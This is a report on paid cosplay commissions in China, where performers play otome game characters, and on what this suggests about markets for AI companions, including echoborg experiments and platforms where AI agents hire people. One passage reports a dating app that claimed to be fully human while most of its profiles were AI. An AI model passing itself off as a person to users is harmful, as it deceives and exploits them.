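# Paid human embodiment of game and AI characters, and what it suggests about future markets for companionship

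## The products, the paid performers and the economic terms

In China, and among Chinese people living abroad, some video game fans pay a cosplayer to spend a day with them as a game character. Cosplay, short for "costume play", is the hobby of dressing up and performing as characters from games, comics and animation. Fans call the paid version a cosplay commission, and the person who pays is the client. Most often, the client and the performer are both women and the character is a man.

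New Zealand's public broadcaster described one such purchase in Auckland (RNZ, *The 'fantasy date' trend Chinese women are embracing* (2025)). A woman contacted Jenny Zhang, a 23-year-old cosplayer, through the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu and asked her to play Xavier for the woman's 18th birthday. Xavier is a male lead in the mobile game *Love and Deepspace*. On such dates, the cosplayer stays in character while holding the client's hand, carrying her bags, and giving her flowers or a small present. Zhang said women play the men because a convincing Xavier requires close knowledge of the game, which few men play, and because some clients worry about their safety on a date with a man.

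The sums are modest but not trivial for a student. A 20-year-old undergraduate in Hangzhou spent about 1,400 yuan (roughly US$200) on her first commission, according to *花千元“租”个纸片人* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 潮新闻. The headline refers to "renting" a "paper person", slang for a character who exists only as a drawing. The student had found that fantasies about a fictional lover were not enough to comfort her under the pressures of university. She said she knew that a commission was make-believe, but she wanted a real person to hear her.

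### Otome games

Xavier comes from an otome game, a story-based romance game made for women (*otome* is Japanese for "maiden"). The player takes the part of the heroine, and what she chooses to say or do at certain moments brings one of several male characters closer to her. Gao, Guo and You (2025) explain in *Parasocial Interactions in Otome Games* that players of the Chinese titles also collect and upgrade cards of the male leads, which unlock more text messages, phone calls and date scenes. Much of the money comes from gacha, the sale of random draws from a pool of cards, some available only for a short time.

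Otome games became popular in China in 2017 with *Mr. Love: Queen's Choice*, from the Shanghai studio Papergames. In January 2024, the studio released *Love and Deepspace*, the first Chinese otome game in 3D. A later update let the male leads say each player's name aloud.

Even so, an otome character follows a script, and players cannot touch him. Gao and colleagues interviewed 25 Chinese women between March and July 2023 about the character each remembered best. The women valued the emotional support these characters gave them. The only significant shortcoming to emerge was the lack of physical contact, and only a minority raised it. The researchers had looked for women who posted popular otome content on Xiaohongshu and had played for at least six months, so the sample would include few players who had tried the games and found them unsatisfying. The interviews also predate *Love and Deepspace*.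 With those limits, they suggest that only a minority of players want a character with a physical body, which fits a market where millions play and far fewer book a cosplayer.

### The size of the market

Press accounts differ widely on how much Chinese women's games earn, although they cite the same research firm, Gamma Data. 潮新闻 reports more than 8 billion yuan for 2024, up 124.1% in a year, with otome games making up over 60% of the total, or roughly 5 billion yuan. KrASIA's *Women power China’s USD 1 billion romance gaming market*, a reprint from Nikkei Asia, gives the same total and growth rate. RNZ reports 95.8 billion yuan, also with growth of a little over 124%.

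Gamma Data's own market totals rule out RNZ's figure of 95.8 billion yuan for women's games in 2024. *2026中国游戏产业趋势及潜力分析报告* (2026), the yearly industry report from Gamma Data (伽马数据), puts the whole Chinese games market at 303.0 billion yuan in 2023 and 325.8 billion in 2024. RNZ's figure would be 29% of the 2024 total. To reach it by growing 124%, women's games would have had to add about 53 billion yuan in one year. The entire market added only 23 billion, so all other games together would have had to shrink by 30 billion. *中国発の女性向けゲーム市場* (2024), from the Japanese trade agency JETRO, puts the whole market at a record 91.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2024, which is less than RNZ's annual figure for women's games alone. A figure of 8 billion fits these totals. It would make women's games about 2.5% of the market, with growth of some 4.4 billion yuan in the year *Love and Deepspace*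 came out.

Revenue figures for *Love and Deepspace* also need care. The game earned around 6 billion yuan in 2024, according to TechNode's *Chinese female-targeted game developer Papergames earned $0.95 billion revenue in 2024* (2025). That is more than the otome share of the 8 billion, but TechNode's figure is worldwide and the 8 billion covers only China. The data firm Sensor Tower, cited by KrASIA, put the game's revenue at nearly US$400 million, about half as much. For 2025, the consultancy iiMedia counted 2.73 billion yuan across 24 women's games on Apple devices, nearly half of it from *Love and Deepspace*, according to 虎嗅网's *《夜幕之下》翻车，“女性向”万能牌失灵？* (2026). Apple's store is only part of the market, so the lower figure is not evidence of a collapse.

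Individual players' spending puts the price of commissions in context better than any total does. A 22-year-old office worker told Nikkei Asia that she had spent around 6,000 yuan on *Love and Deepspace* in a year and a half. By comparison, 1,400 yuan for a day with the character looks like a large purchase within an already expensive hobby.

### AI companions and their users

An AI companion is a chatbot with a lasting character, which people use for friendship, romance or comfort. Some companions live in dedicated apps. In *China's AI Boyfriends*, Zhang and Lu describe trying several in 2024, including Xingye, from the Chinese AI company MiniMax. Xingye users can write a character's backstory and opening line, and other users can then talk to the character. The app also sells random draws of character cards, a business model taken from otome games. Other companions are user-created agents,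 which are personas people build inside a general AI app such as Doubao or Qwen. Companies removed many Chinese companions in July 2026 under new rules.

Players can easily recreate game characters in chatbots, and some do. Chi Cheng, a 29-year-old master's student profiled in KrASIA's *The women falling in love with AI*, gave a description of Xavier's personality to both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. She could exchange more than 50,000 words with her two Xaviers in a few days. The game had added a batch of new scenes only about once a month, but the chatbots answered whenever she wrote and discussed whatever she liked, including what she had eaten that day.

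The mix of people who use such products varies by region. Zilan Qian's *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends* gives worldwide traffic estimates from a scan of the most popular AI companion platforms as of April 2025. Across the top 55, male users outnumbered female users by about 7 to 3. The 8 to 2 ratio sometimes quoted for all users applies only to those aged 18 to 24, the largest age group. More than half of the companies in the scan were headquartered in the United States, and a tenth in China.

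In China, by contrast, most users seem to be women, though the evidence is weaker and includes no count of users. Qian says that user data there are limited. Market analysts believe that the products mainly attract women, many product managers picture their customer as a woman of 25 to 35, and the leading apps feature male characters most prominently. Zhang and Lu also describe an overwhelming majority of women, based on interviews and the appearance of the apps.

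Both articles attribute this to the circumstances of women's lives. Marriage is declining steeply, and educated single women in the cities have reason to see romance as risky. Zhang and Lu point to discrimination at work and weak legal protection in cases of divorce and domestic violence. But the law also restricts supply. China bans pornography, and sexual content is a large part of the appeal of AI girlfriends elsewhere. If the product that draws most men is illegal, women will dominate the legal market regardless of what men want to buy. Qian acknowledges that demand and supply are hard to separate here. For the same reason, findings about the young men who use American apps are a poor guide to Chinese women who might hire a cosplayer.

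### Persona, attention and physical presence

A persona is a name, a history, a manner and a set of feelings that different performers can take on. One persona, Xavier, appears on a phone, in a chat window and at a lunch table in Auckland. The game studio writes him, a chatbot answers as him, and a hired person plays him in person. In this report, embodiment means that a hired person gives the persona a body.

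Someone who sells companionship can therefore supply three separate things: a persona, attention and physical presence. The persona is cheap to copy once it exists. Attention means responses that fit what a particular customer has just said or done. Physical presence means a body that can hold a hand or sit across a table.

Some products offer only part of the combination of persona, presence and attention. According to a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA, 1,200 women at a fan convention in Shanghai in July 2025 won a few minutes each in a photo session with men dressed as the *Love and Deepspace* leads. They got persona and presence, but very little attention. Chi's chatbots gave her persona and nearly unlimited attention without presence. A cosplay commission combines all three, and it costs more because a performer can attend to only one client for the day.

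In this report, "attention" means only the responsiveness that a customer can observe, so a chatbot's replies can count as attention. That usage is open to dispute. The Hangzhou student would probably reject it, since she wanted a real person to hear her. A separate term, introduced below, covers the extra amount a customer may pay for a human listener.

Performers do emotional labour, which is paid work that consists of showing or managing feelings for a customer. Zhang listens to a client's worries about work or school and comforts her as Xavier would, however Zhang's own day is going. People also use the term more loosely for unpaid care within couples. Hee-seung Irene Lee, a lecturer at the University of Auckland, uses it this way when she tells RNZ that many young women find conventional relationships demand an unequal share of it from them. A client who commissions a performer may be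 tired of doing this work unpaid, and is paying another woman to do it for her.

### Substitutes, complements and the human premium

Two goods are substitutes if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it raises that demand. A free chatbot that plays Xavier is a substitute for a cosplay commission if a student stops booking cosplayers because the chatbot plays him well enough for her. It is a complement if months of chatting make her want to meet him, and she books a cosplayer she would never otherwise have hired.

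Economists measure the relation with the cross-price elasticity:

*E* = (percentage change in paid human hours bought) ÷ (percentage change in the price of AI company)

If the price of a companion app halves and bookings of cosplayers fall by 10%, *E* is −10 ÷ −50, or +0.2, and the positive sign means the app and the cosplayers are substitutes. If bookings rise by 10% instead, *E* is −0.2, and they are complements. Many chatbots are already free, so "price" here also takes quality into account, and a model that plays the character better for the same money counts as a price cut.

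Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and what she paid. A client who would have paid 1,000 yuan for a day that cost 700 has a surplus of 300 yuan. The measure takes a buyer's wishes as given, which is awkward in this market. Chi told KrASIA that she would lose her mind if she had to give up the game and ChatGPT, so her surplus is presumably large. She also said that before using them she had not known how deeply she needed to be understood and loved. If a product creates the need it meets, it can produce a large surplus without leaving the buyer better off than before.

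The human premium is the extra amount a buyer pays for a service because a person rather than a machine provides it. If someone would pay 20 yuan for an hour of text chat with a bot and 50 yuan for the same hour with a person, the premium is 30 yuan. The two services must otherwise be the same. The price gap between a free chatbot and a 1,400-yuan commission doesn't measure the premium, because most of that gap may be the price of having someone physically present.

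The premium for a human performer could also be negative. Gamma Data argues that AI-driven game characters appeal to players because they offer company without the clashes of temper and habit that come with real people. In its survey, 60.1% of respondents called themselves introverted and 49% preferred being alone. These figures don't show that respondents prefer machines to people, and the firm was making a case for a business opportunity, but some buyers may well pay to avoid human company.

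The question in the following cases is whether cheap AI company reduces or increases demand for paid human company. Chi's case shows how easy the evidence is to misread. She sees little reason to date men now that she has Xavier, which looks like substitution, but the dates she gave up were unpaid. She is also saving for a humanoid robot in his likeness. A game and a chatbot have made her want him in physical form, but if she gets the robot, cosplayers will earn nothing from that demand.

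Market totals can also mislead. A hit like *Love and Deepspace* sends some players to chatbots and others to cosplayers, so both trades can grow together even if each takes customers from the other. Chatbots may also affect demand for each of the three things on sale differently. A chatbot competes most directly with a performer's attention, but it may also strengthen a client's attachment to the persona, and with it her wish for the physical presence that software cannot supply.

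## Cosplay commissions in China

A player can open a game or chatbot in seconds, but a day with a cosplayer can take weeks to arrange. The client has to find someone who can play the character she wants, agree on what the day will include, and often pay a deposit before they meet.

### Finding a performer and planning the day

Clients look for cosplayers on Xiaohongshu and on Xianyu, an online marketplace similar to eBay. Some clients post their own ads, which in 2023 gave the character, the fee and whether the cosplayer had to be willing to kiss, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Newest Dating Craze*. Shanghai Daily's *Why is China's youth hooked on Cosplay commissions?* describes the "commission sheets" that performers post, which list their prices, location, height, skills, temperament and the characters they can play. Some cosplayers start taking commissions because fans ask them to.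 In *Hiring a "Virtual Boyfriend"*, published on the media scholar Henry Jenkins's blog, a cosplayer describes going to an otome event dressed as a male character and being asked several times whether she took commissions.

The Hangzhou student who spent about 1,400 yuan on her first commission chose her cosplayer on Xianyu. 潮新闻 gives her the pseudonym Cheng Xin. She said a client in no hurry can settle on someone within a month. She wanted a cosplayer who clearly stated her hours, price, skills and gifts, and who was level-headed about the transaction.

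The client and performer then exchange questionnaires. The client says whether she wants the cosplayer in role all day, what kinds of touch she accepts and how she wants to spend the time. According to Shanghai Daily, she can also ask for extras such as chats before and after the date, matching profile pictures or pet names. RNZ quotes one prompt, "What do you hope I'll do for you?" The two work out a script together. Xiaozi, a 21-year-old performer in the northern city of Taiyuan, told the local evening paper that her clients book one or two weeks ahead and that she studies the character in the meantime (太原晚报, *“定制化情感陪伴”服务火了*, 2026).

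潮新闻 reported that seven hours with a cosplayer usually cost 300 to 800 yuan in July 2026. A day in Beijing or Shanghai cost more than 1,000 yuan, and some popular performers charged extra during the summer holidays. A year earlier, RNZ reported that a full day in Beijing cost 600 to 800 yuan. Neither outlet explained how it collected its prices, so they may not have actually risen.

Cheng paid half as a deposit. Before the date, she gave the cosplayer a "boyfriend wallet", money to spend on meals and presents for her so that the character could appear to treat her. Afterwards, she paid the balance and reimbursed whatever the cosplayer had spent beyond the wallet. If the fee was within the usual range, at least 600 of her 1,400 yuan went on the outing rather than to the cosplayer.

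### The day in role

Most dates resemble any young couple's day out. Cheng's plan was a shopping mall, a meal and photographs in a rented guesthouse. A client in AFP's *Young Chinese women hire female cosplayers to play dream men* had tea, then attended a doll-painting workshop and a cake-decorating class, and finished with hotpot and a walk. Staff at the cake shop said dozens of such pairs sometimes came in on a busy day.

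The performer has to improvise around the plan. He Ming, a cosplayer who spoke to Shanghai Daily, likes to greet new clients with "Long time no see" so that they can skip introductions. When one client took photos with another cosplayer, He Ming played the jealous boyfriend and accused her of cheating. He Ming, who is a woman, had also asked friends which public toilet she should use while dressed as a man, and they settled on the women's.

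Some clients stage a particular scene. A 24-year-old identified by the pseudonym Lin An in 重庆商报's *租借浪漫 年轻女性捧红cos委托* (2025) had a cosplayer in a white suit dance for her, go down on one knee and propose. A law graduate from Nanning hired a cosplayer to attend her graduation in character. She told Gui (2025), in *Romance in pixels*, that she wanted the character she loved to share an important moment in her life rather than an ordinary date. Not every commission is romantic. Li He, a cosplayer who mostly plays female characters, told 潮新闻 that some clients want a tolerant older sister and others a mischievous younger one. At least one client has hired a cosplayer to play her AI boyfriend.

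Performers and researchers disagree about how closely a cosplayer has to match the character. *Making Virtual Romance Real* (Wang and Sun, 2026) draws on interviews with seven cosplayers and 18 players, as well as scripts and chat logs. The interviewees judged a date's authenticity more by whether it moved them than by its accuracy. Many preferred what fans call "boyfriend mode", in which the cosplayer mixes the character's traits with her own warmth. He Ming, however, was left unmoved by one commission as a client and decided that the cosplayer had not understood the character well enough. Online complaints are often about cosplayers who look nothing like their photos.

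How Wang and Sun chose their interviewees may explain part of the difference. They recruited on Xiaohongshu, accepted only people with at least six months' experience of both otome games and commissions, and asked them to suggest others. This would exclude clients who booked once, found the cosplayer unconvincing as the character and gave up. Resemblance and knowledge of the story may be the minimum clients expect, with warmth deciding whether they come back.

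Wang and Sun also argue that commissions differ from other kinds of paid intimacy because both sides do emotional labour. The client fills in the questionnaire, helps to keep up the atmosphere and gives feedback, and the cosplayer adjusts her performance in response. Their account of the date is convincing, but the comparison with other paid intimacy is less so, because they interviewed nobody who buys or sells another form of company. An earlier version, *Shaping Virtual Romance in Real Life* (Wang and Sun, 2025), drew almost identical conclusions from about 15 to 20 participants.

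After the farewell, the performer may still write to the client about the day, answer messages and ask for feedback. The reporter from Shanghai Daily booked a character from the game *Tears of Themis*, who tied the reporter's shoelaces and carried the reporter's bag. The account of the day that the cosplayer sent afterwards was more moving than either gesture. Wang Yan (a pseudonym), a student who has completed about 50 commissions in three years, gives each client free presents: a piece of jewellery like the character's, a handmade charm, a handwritten letter, or flowers wrapped in the character's colours.

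### What a performer earns

Wang Yan told 潮新闻 that she replaces her wig after every four or five commissions and that a new one costs 480 to 600 yuan. Wigs therefore cost her between 96 yuan (480 ÷ 5) and 150 yuan (600 ÷ 4) per commission. Xiaozi in Taiyuan spends at least two hours on make-up before a date, so a seven-hour booking takes her at least nine hours.

| | Low fee, costly wig | High fee, cheap wig |
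|---|---|---|
| Fee for seven hours | 300 yuan | 800 yuan |
| Wig, per commission | 150 yuan | 96 yuan |
| Left after the wig | 150 yuan | 704 yuan |
| Left per hour, over nine hours | about 17 yuan | about 78 yuan |

The performer still has to pay for costumes and gifts out of what is left. Wang Yan prefers made-to-order costumes and keeps shoes with lifts of several heights so that she can be the right amount taller than each client. The table also leaves out the hours she spends on the game's story. She says she makes little profit and takes commissions mainly to cover her costs.

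Shanghai Daily calls high profits the main attraction of the work and cites fees of 300 to 1,000 yuan a day, with more for the best-known performers, but these fees don't account for the performers' expenses. A cosplayer who is booked often and can reuse one costume many times may do well. At the low end, 重庆商报 reports that one performer charged 260 yuan for eight hours, and the make-up artist cost another 130.

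Many performers have reasons besides money. A 23-year-old primary school teacher in Anhui province told Sixth Tone that she volunteered for commissions even though the hairnet hurt. Beimin, a student in Taiyuan who has done more than 20 commissions, told Gui that she doesn't particularly want a romance of her own but enjoys taking care of people. Wang Yan says much the same. Hobbyists like these in effect subsidise their clients. A company that had to recruit performers for the wage alone would probably have to charge more, so today's prices are a limited guide to a larger trade.

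### Why women play the men

Safety and knowledge of the games, the explanations Jenny Zhang gave in Auckland, also come up repeatedly in China. Gui and Shanghai Daily both put safety first among the reasons. Jony Lin, a 26-year-old client from Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that her men could be "paper, acrylic, iron, or virtual" but not "carbon-based creatures". Rynee Ren, a 20-year-old student from Ningbo, said that the men she had dated either wanted sex or acted as if she were out of their league, and that with a woman she did not fear judgement or harassment.

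Performers also take a risk, since a cosplayer is meeting a stranger who has paid to hold her hand. *Collective Creation of Intimacy* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2024), an interview study of people who take part in commissions, found that the digital platforms connecting cosplayers and clients often lack adequate safeguards. The risk is lower for both sides when both are women, but some clients still take precautions. One 22-year-old client in a 重庆商报 article meets cosplayers only in public places and won't share a room with one or be alone with one late at night.

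Performers need to know the game so they can answer in character when the conversation goes off script. Wang Yan will take a photo booking for a character she doesn't know, but she plays a role only after finishing the character's story. Men could learn these stories too, so the need for this knowledge better explains why few men are ready to perform now than why clients would turn a man down.

Clients also say that women play the characters better. *Performing Fantasy*, Zeng's outline of a planned study, reports from early observation of social media that fans think women are safer and better at looking right and giving care. But a preference for women's looks and manner cannot be the whole reason clients choose them, because the players who won photo sessions at the Shanghai convention in 2025 were happy to meet men dressed as the *Love and Deepspace* leads. Those meetings lasted a few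 minutes in a crowded hall. Safety matters far more on a commission, where a client spends a day with one person and may tell that person things she has told nobody else.

### A conventional romance with an unconventional cast

Researchers disagree about how far two women break with the usual rules of romance when one dresses as a man to court the other.

Zeng reads commissions as a queer practice because the intimacy is between two women, one of them plays a male character, and their time together falls outside the expected sequence of courtship, marriage and children. This is a hypothesis, since Zeng's team planned 40 interviews but the outline has no results. In *What is Love?*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Tingting Zhou (2025) makes the related argument that clients who date male characters played by women challenge traditional gender roles. Zhou bases this on interviews and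 a study of the author's own experience.

In *Love by Commission*, a Duke University master's thesis that draws on observation and interviews, Yan (2026) is more sceptical. Yan argues that the romance often stays heteronormative, meaning that it treats a man and a woman in their customary roles as the natural model, even though a woman in a man's suit may look transgressive. Experts cited by AFP see this as part of the appeal, because clients can act out an idealised version of such a relationship.

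The dates mostly support Yan, as the "man" behaves like a traditional suitor. The cosplayer carries the bag, opens the door, pays from the wallet and proposes on one knee. When the wind lifted Jony Lin's skirt at a traffic light, her cosplayer stepped behind her to cover her.

The opposing argument is that the client is in charge. She decides how much touch to allow, helps write the script, pays for everything and knows when the commission will end. She gets the courtesies of an old-fashioned courtship without having to defer to the man who offers them. Performers can experiment too. The teacher in Anhui hoped to find a maturity she felt she lacked, and wondered what it would be like to be a grown man for a day.

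So a commission can follow a conventional script and still give the woman unusual control over it. Nobody seems to have followed clients for long enough to find out whether that control changes what they accept from men afterwards. The clients who spoke to Sixth Tone wanted partners with feminist views, but those who explained where their ideas of a good relationship came from credited the games.

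### Attachment after the date

Clients often describe the days after a commission as "withdrawal" (戒断反应), a term borrowed from addiction. Yu An, a 23-year-old who spoke to 潮新闻 under a pseudonym, compared her date to a fairy tale in which everything centered on her wishes. She was very sad when they parted, and afterward the date seemed like nothing more than a purchase. She also found it hard to tell whether she was attached to the character or to the woman who had played him.

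In their interviews, Zhou and colleagues also found emotional vulnerability, dependence, and a blurred line between the performed role and genuine feeling. But they found that commissions gave participants personal support, helped them recover emotionally, and let them explore who they were. Interviews can show that people have such experiences, though not how many clients become dependent or for how long.

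Some clients take withdrawal as a sign of quality. He Ming told Shanghai Daily that when she doesn't feel it, she worries that she has wasted her money. Another client, A Nai, spent the following days happily going over the date in her mind and soon wanted to book again. Li Xiaojun, who heads the department of psychological and behavioural medicine at Beijing's Jishuitan Hospital, sees features of pathological addiction in clients' dependence and compares it to video game addiction in 重庆商报. That comparison may fit some clients better than others. A Nai's mood sounds like the end of a good holiday, while Lin An had a friend who became distraught whenever a cosplayer was slow to answer her messages.

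For other clients, the intensity fades. The 22-year-old who meets cosplayers only in public was nervous and excited at first, but after more dates, the meetings felt like outings with a friend, and she would rather go out with her real friends. Another client booked Beimin eight times in a year. Beimin says the client was very depressed when they met but later found goals of her own, and commissions became "a bit of seasoning in her life". Beimin is describing her own good influence, and the client may remember it differently.

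Attachment can become very expensive. After the proposal, Lin An paid her cosplayer to play that character for nobody else. She had meant to book once, for 7,000 or 8,000 yuan, but booked four times and spent 60,000, including travel and other costs. She stopped when she could no longer separate the character from the woman playing him. Rynee Ren considered a similar offer, and Shanghai Daily reports that some clients will pay six-figure sums for exclusive service. These clients already have the performer's attention during a booking, so the extra money pays for the assurance that other clients won't have it at other times.

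A friend talked Ren out of hiring a cosplayer, telling her to spend the money in the game instead, on the "real" character, who would never change his mind about her. He courts every other player too, but Ren does not have to see it. For her, at least, the game and the cosplayer competed for the same money. But the game was also why she wanted to meet him, and she had already spent around 15,000 yuan on it.

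In the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called this movement from screen to person "quasi-virtual intimacy". In Wang and Sun's summary, people who form feelings in a virtual setting seek to ground them in contact with another person. If that is generally true, games are complements to commissions, and chatbots may be too. Interviews with people who have bought or performed commissions cannot establish this, because every client interviewed had gone from the screen to a person, so the interviews can't show how many attached players never want to. Among the players whom Gao and colleagues interviewed about the games themselves, only a minority missed physical contact.

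Clients' attachment can burden performers. Ren said that she "almost became a stalker", repeatedly checking her cosplayer's social media pages to work out what she was doing. Performers cannot easily hide these accounts because they find clients through them. Other clients ask too much. Cosplayers complained to 重庆商报 of full days with no time for food or rest, and one client wanted a cosplayer to sing her to sleep. The cosplayer, who was not a singer, repeated the nursery rhyme "Two Tigers".

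Some performers also harass clients. In one case Shanghai Daily describes, clients accused a cosplayer of sexual harassment after she repeatedly flirted with those she found attractive. The accusation became public, but she kept taking commissions. The women-only rule removes the danger clients fear most, but it may lead them to underestimate the remaining risks.

### Deposits, minors and copyright

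Clients and cosplayers find each other on Xianyu and Xiaohongshu, but they usually arrange the details and payment on WeChat, with no written contract and no platform to hold the money. Posts on one Chinese social media topic, about commissions to avoid, have had more than 73 million views, according to 潮新闻. That figure doesn't measure complaints, since many readers were no doubt only curious. The posts describe cosplayers who looked wrong, changed the date at the last minute, ran up unexplained costs, overstepped physical limits or kept a deposit. Cosplayers also report clients who cancel late or leave without paying.

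Clients and performers have little recourse except to name each other in public. Wang Yan suggests that a client who cancels should lose her deposit and a performer who cancels should return double. Some performers in Taiyuan want a proper platform to check cosplayers' identities and show how well they know each character. Such a platform could also hold the balance until the date is over and keep out performers with a record of harassment.

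Some clients are minors. A high-school student born in 2009 told 太原晚报 that she had booked three commissions, at 200 to 400 yuan each, one of them with Sylus from *Love and Deepspace*. A lawyer in the city advised that minors should get a guardian's consent or bring the guardian along. But a performer may not know that a client is a minor. He Ming said that cosplayers do not ask for identity papers, and recalled a client who had hidden that she was under age. This is a risk for performers as well as minors, since an adult performer may find that she has spent the day as a child's paid boyfriend.

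A cosplayer may also need a licence from the studio that owns the character. Han Xiao, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Kangda, argues in 重庆商报 that a commission probably falls outside the exceptions in Chinese copyright law, which allow people to use a work for their own enjoyment or in a non-profit performance. A cosplayer who charges and takes bookings from anyone is doing neither. Without a licence, she may infringe the owner's rights to copy, alter and perform the work, and a further right if she posts the result online. By that reasoning, the teacher in Anhui would be less likely to infringe when she charged nothing.

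No Chinese court appears to have ruled on the argument in a case about a commission, and no game company seems to have said publicly whether fans may charge to play its characters. Studios have little reason to sue, because commission clients are among their most devoted players and a cosplayer who walks through a shopping mall as Xavier advertises the game for free. A studio would have more reason to object if it began selling such dates itself.

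## People hired to play an AI companion or speak its words

The clients described so far hired people to play game characters. Jade Gu hires someone to play a character who also talks to her every day as a chatbot, Johanna Costigan reported in WIRED in 2026.

### Jade Gu and Charlie

Gu met Charlie in an otome game. She rebuilt him on the companion app Xingye, where she now talks to him for about three hours a day and edits his replies. A few times a year, she pays a female student 720 yuan (about US$100) to play Charlie for a day.

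Gu spends far more time with the Charlie chatbot than with the student hired to play the character. Three hours a day with the chatbot comes to 1,095 hours a year. If "a few times" means three and each day with the student lasts eight hours, she spends 24 hours a year with the student, or about one hour for every 46 with the chatbot. Those 24 hours cost her 2,160 yuan.

Charlie was a game character first, and players book commissions without using a chatbot, so Gu's case doesn't show that the chatbot created demand for a cosplayer. Gu might have hired the same student if she had never opened Xingye. She might even have hired her more often, since the daily chats may satisfy some of her wish for Charlie's company.

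No other case of a client hiring someone to play her own AI companion seems to be on record in Chinese or English. There may well be more, because a client who books Xavier doesn't have to tell the performer that she also chats with him on her phone.

At least one business has hired people to appear on camera for a service run mostly by AI. According to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026), the AI company Anthropic uncovered a studio in China that ran more than 20 versions of a dating app for users in the United States. The service advertised itself as fully human, but three in four profiles were AI, and the studio hired real people mainly for video calls. Customers thought they were meeting people, so their spending doesn't show that anyone wants a person to embody an AI companion. AI could fill most of the profiles, but the studio's hiring suggests that it fell short on video calls,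 where customers expect to see someone live.

### What passes from the chatbot to the performer

Gu's performer, a student, seems to learn a character and improvise as him, as other cosplayers do. She calls herself a medium, which suggests that she passes on the words of someone absent, but nothing in Costigan's report shows her using Gu's chat logs or repeating lines the chatbot wrote.

Her fee of 720 yuan also suggests this, since it is within the usual range for an ordinary commission. A single week of Gu's chats amounts to 21 hours of conversation, and a performer who studied even part of that would presumably charge extra.

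Charlie's name, looks, manner and past come from the game, so any performer who has played it can know them. But she can learn the private history that builds up over three hours a day, such as a running joke or what Charlie said the last time Gu was upset, only if Gu explains it to her. Likewise, the chatbot has no record of what happened on the date unless Gu describes it.

Gu can rewrite replies from the Charlie on her phone, which makes him partly her own work. Beforehand, she can brief the student who plays him, and she can correct her during the day, but she can't erase a line that has spoiled the mood. Some buyers would pay less for a companion they can't edit, while others would pay more, because a companion whose every line they can rewrite never really surprises them or turns them down. Wang and Sun's interviewees, many of whom preferred "boyfriend mode" to strict accuracy, seem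 closer to the group that would pay more.

### Cyranoids

Psychologists have tested a more literal kind of medium, a person who speaks only the words someone else supplies. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) traces the method to Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his obedience experiments. In the late 1970s, Milgram began studying conversations in which one person, the "shadower", repeats what a hidden "source" says. He called the pair a cyranoid, after *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play in which a poet tells a handsome but inarticulate nobleman what to say to the woman he is courting.

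The technique depends on speech shadowing, which means repeating words aloud while still listening to them. People can do this in their native language with a lag of a few hundred milliseconds. In a typical modern set-up, a hidden microphone carries the conversation to the source in a soundproof room, and the source answers by radio through the shadower's flesh-coloured earpiece. The other person can neither see nor hear the equipment.

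In one of his pilot studies, Milgram supplied the words for children aged 11 and 12 while teachers interviewed them. None of the teachers noticed that the children were speaking someone else's words, a failure Milgram named the "cyranic illusion". The teachers had no reason to suspect a trick, and a clever adult was supplying fluent sentences. Words from a chatbot of the early 2010s were much harder to pass off as a person's own.

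### Echoborgs

Kevin Corti replicated two of Milgram's pilot studies for his London School of Economics thesis, *Developing the cyranoid method*. He then used a chatbot, instead of a hidden person, to supply the words a human speaks. Corti and Gillespie call this human speaker an echoborg. They ran three experiments, all with ten-minute conversations.

The first was a Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a person from a machine. The 82 participants worked in pairs. One member of each pair, the interrogator, typed messages to the other and to the chatbot Cleverbot, and then had to say which was human. In 21 pairs, the interrogator read the answers on a screen. In the other 20, two women sat facing the interrogator and spoke the answers, and the interrogator knew the women were only repeating what they heard.

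Eighteen of the 20 interrogators who heard women speak the answers identified the human correctly, as did all 21 who read the answers. But Cleverbot seemed more human when a woman spoke its words, and its average rating for human-likeness rose from 2.14 to 4.05 on a ten-point scale. The real person's answers scored 8.76 as text and 8.15 aloud, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In their second experiment, Corti and Gillespie told 58 people that their partner was either speaking a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from the chatbot Cleverbot. Eleven of the 30 people who read the words on a screen thought a person was pretending to be a chatbot. Twenty-two of the 28 who sat opposite a human speaker thought the speaker was pretending and the words were the speaker's own.

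The third experiment is the closest to an ordinary meeting. The researchers told 41 people that they would talk to another participant, without mentioning chatbots. The replies came from three chatbots, Cleverbot, Mitsuku and Rose. Of the 21 people who read the replies, 14 said afterwards, before the researcher raised the subject, that they felt they had talked to a computer. Only 3 of the 20 who met a person who spoke them said the same.

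Fifteen of those 20 people still suspected that the woman was acting or following a script, and several guessed that the study was about shyness or disability. The 20 rated their comfort at 3.44 out of ten, against 5.52 for the people who had read the replies. This time, a human speaker made no significant difference to how human-like the partner seemed. Corti and Gillespie suggest that people expect more understanding when they see a face, so replies that don't follow the conversation feel worse.

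In a later experiment with Cleverbot, Corti and Gillespie (2016) found that people tried hardest to clear up misunderstandings when they faced a human speaker and did not know that a program was choosing the words. They tried less hard when they faced a screen instead, or when they knew about the program.

These results need adjusting before they apply to a paid companion. Each condition had only 20 to 30 people or pairs, and each experiment used only one or two speakers, so a single woman's manner could have affected the scores. The programs handled conversation poorly, and in the second and third experiments a researcher had to type what participants said, which caused pauses averaging four to six seconds. Current AI models follow a conversation far better and need no typist, so using them would probably remove much of the awkwardness.

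Gu is most like the interrogators in the first experiment, who knew that the women were not speaking for themselves. To them, the real person's answers seemed no more human when a speaker voiced them. If a modern chatbot writes as well as a person types, then speaking its lines aloud may not make Charlie seem any more human either. The performer would still add physical presence, which these experiments hardly tested, since the speakers sat about six feet from the interrogators and did not hold hands with them.

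### Platforms where AI agents hire people

Researchers recruited the speakers in the experiments, but since 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) have also been able to hire people. RentAHuman, a website that the developer Alexander Liteplo launched that February, lets agents search for people by skill and place, book them and pay them.

The first jobs were mostly stunts. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an AI called Symbient that offered US$100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a later stunt, in October, when someone earned US$70 for holding a similar sign in Budapest for two hours. The sign read "An AI hired me for this job", but the customer was a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try the site. In Porto, someone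 answered a listing that gave no reason for the task and earned €9 for walking in slow circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it.

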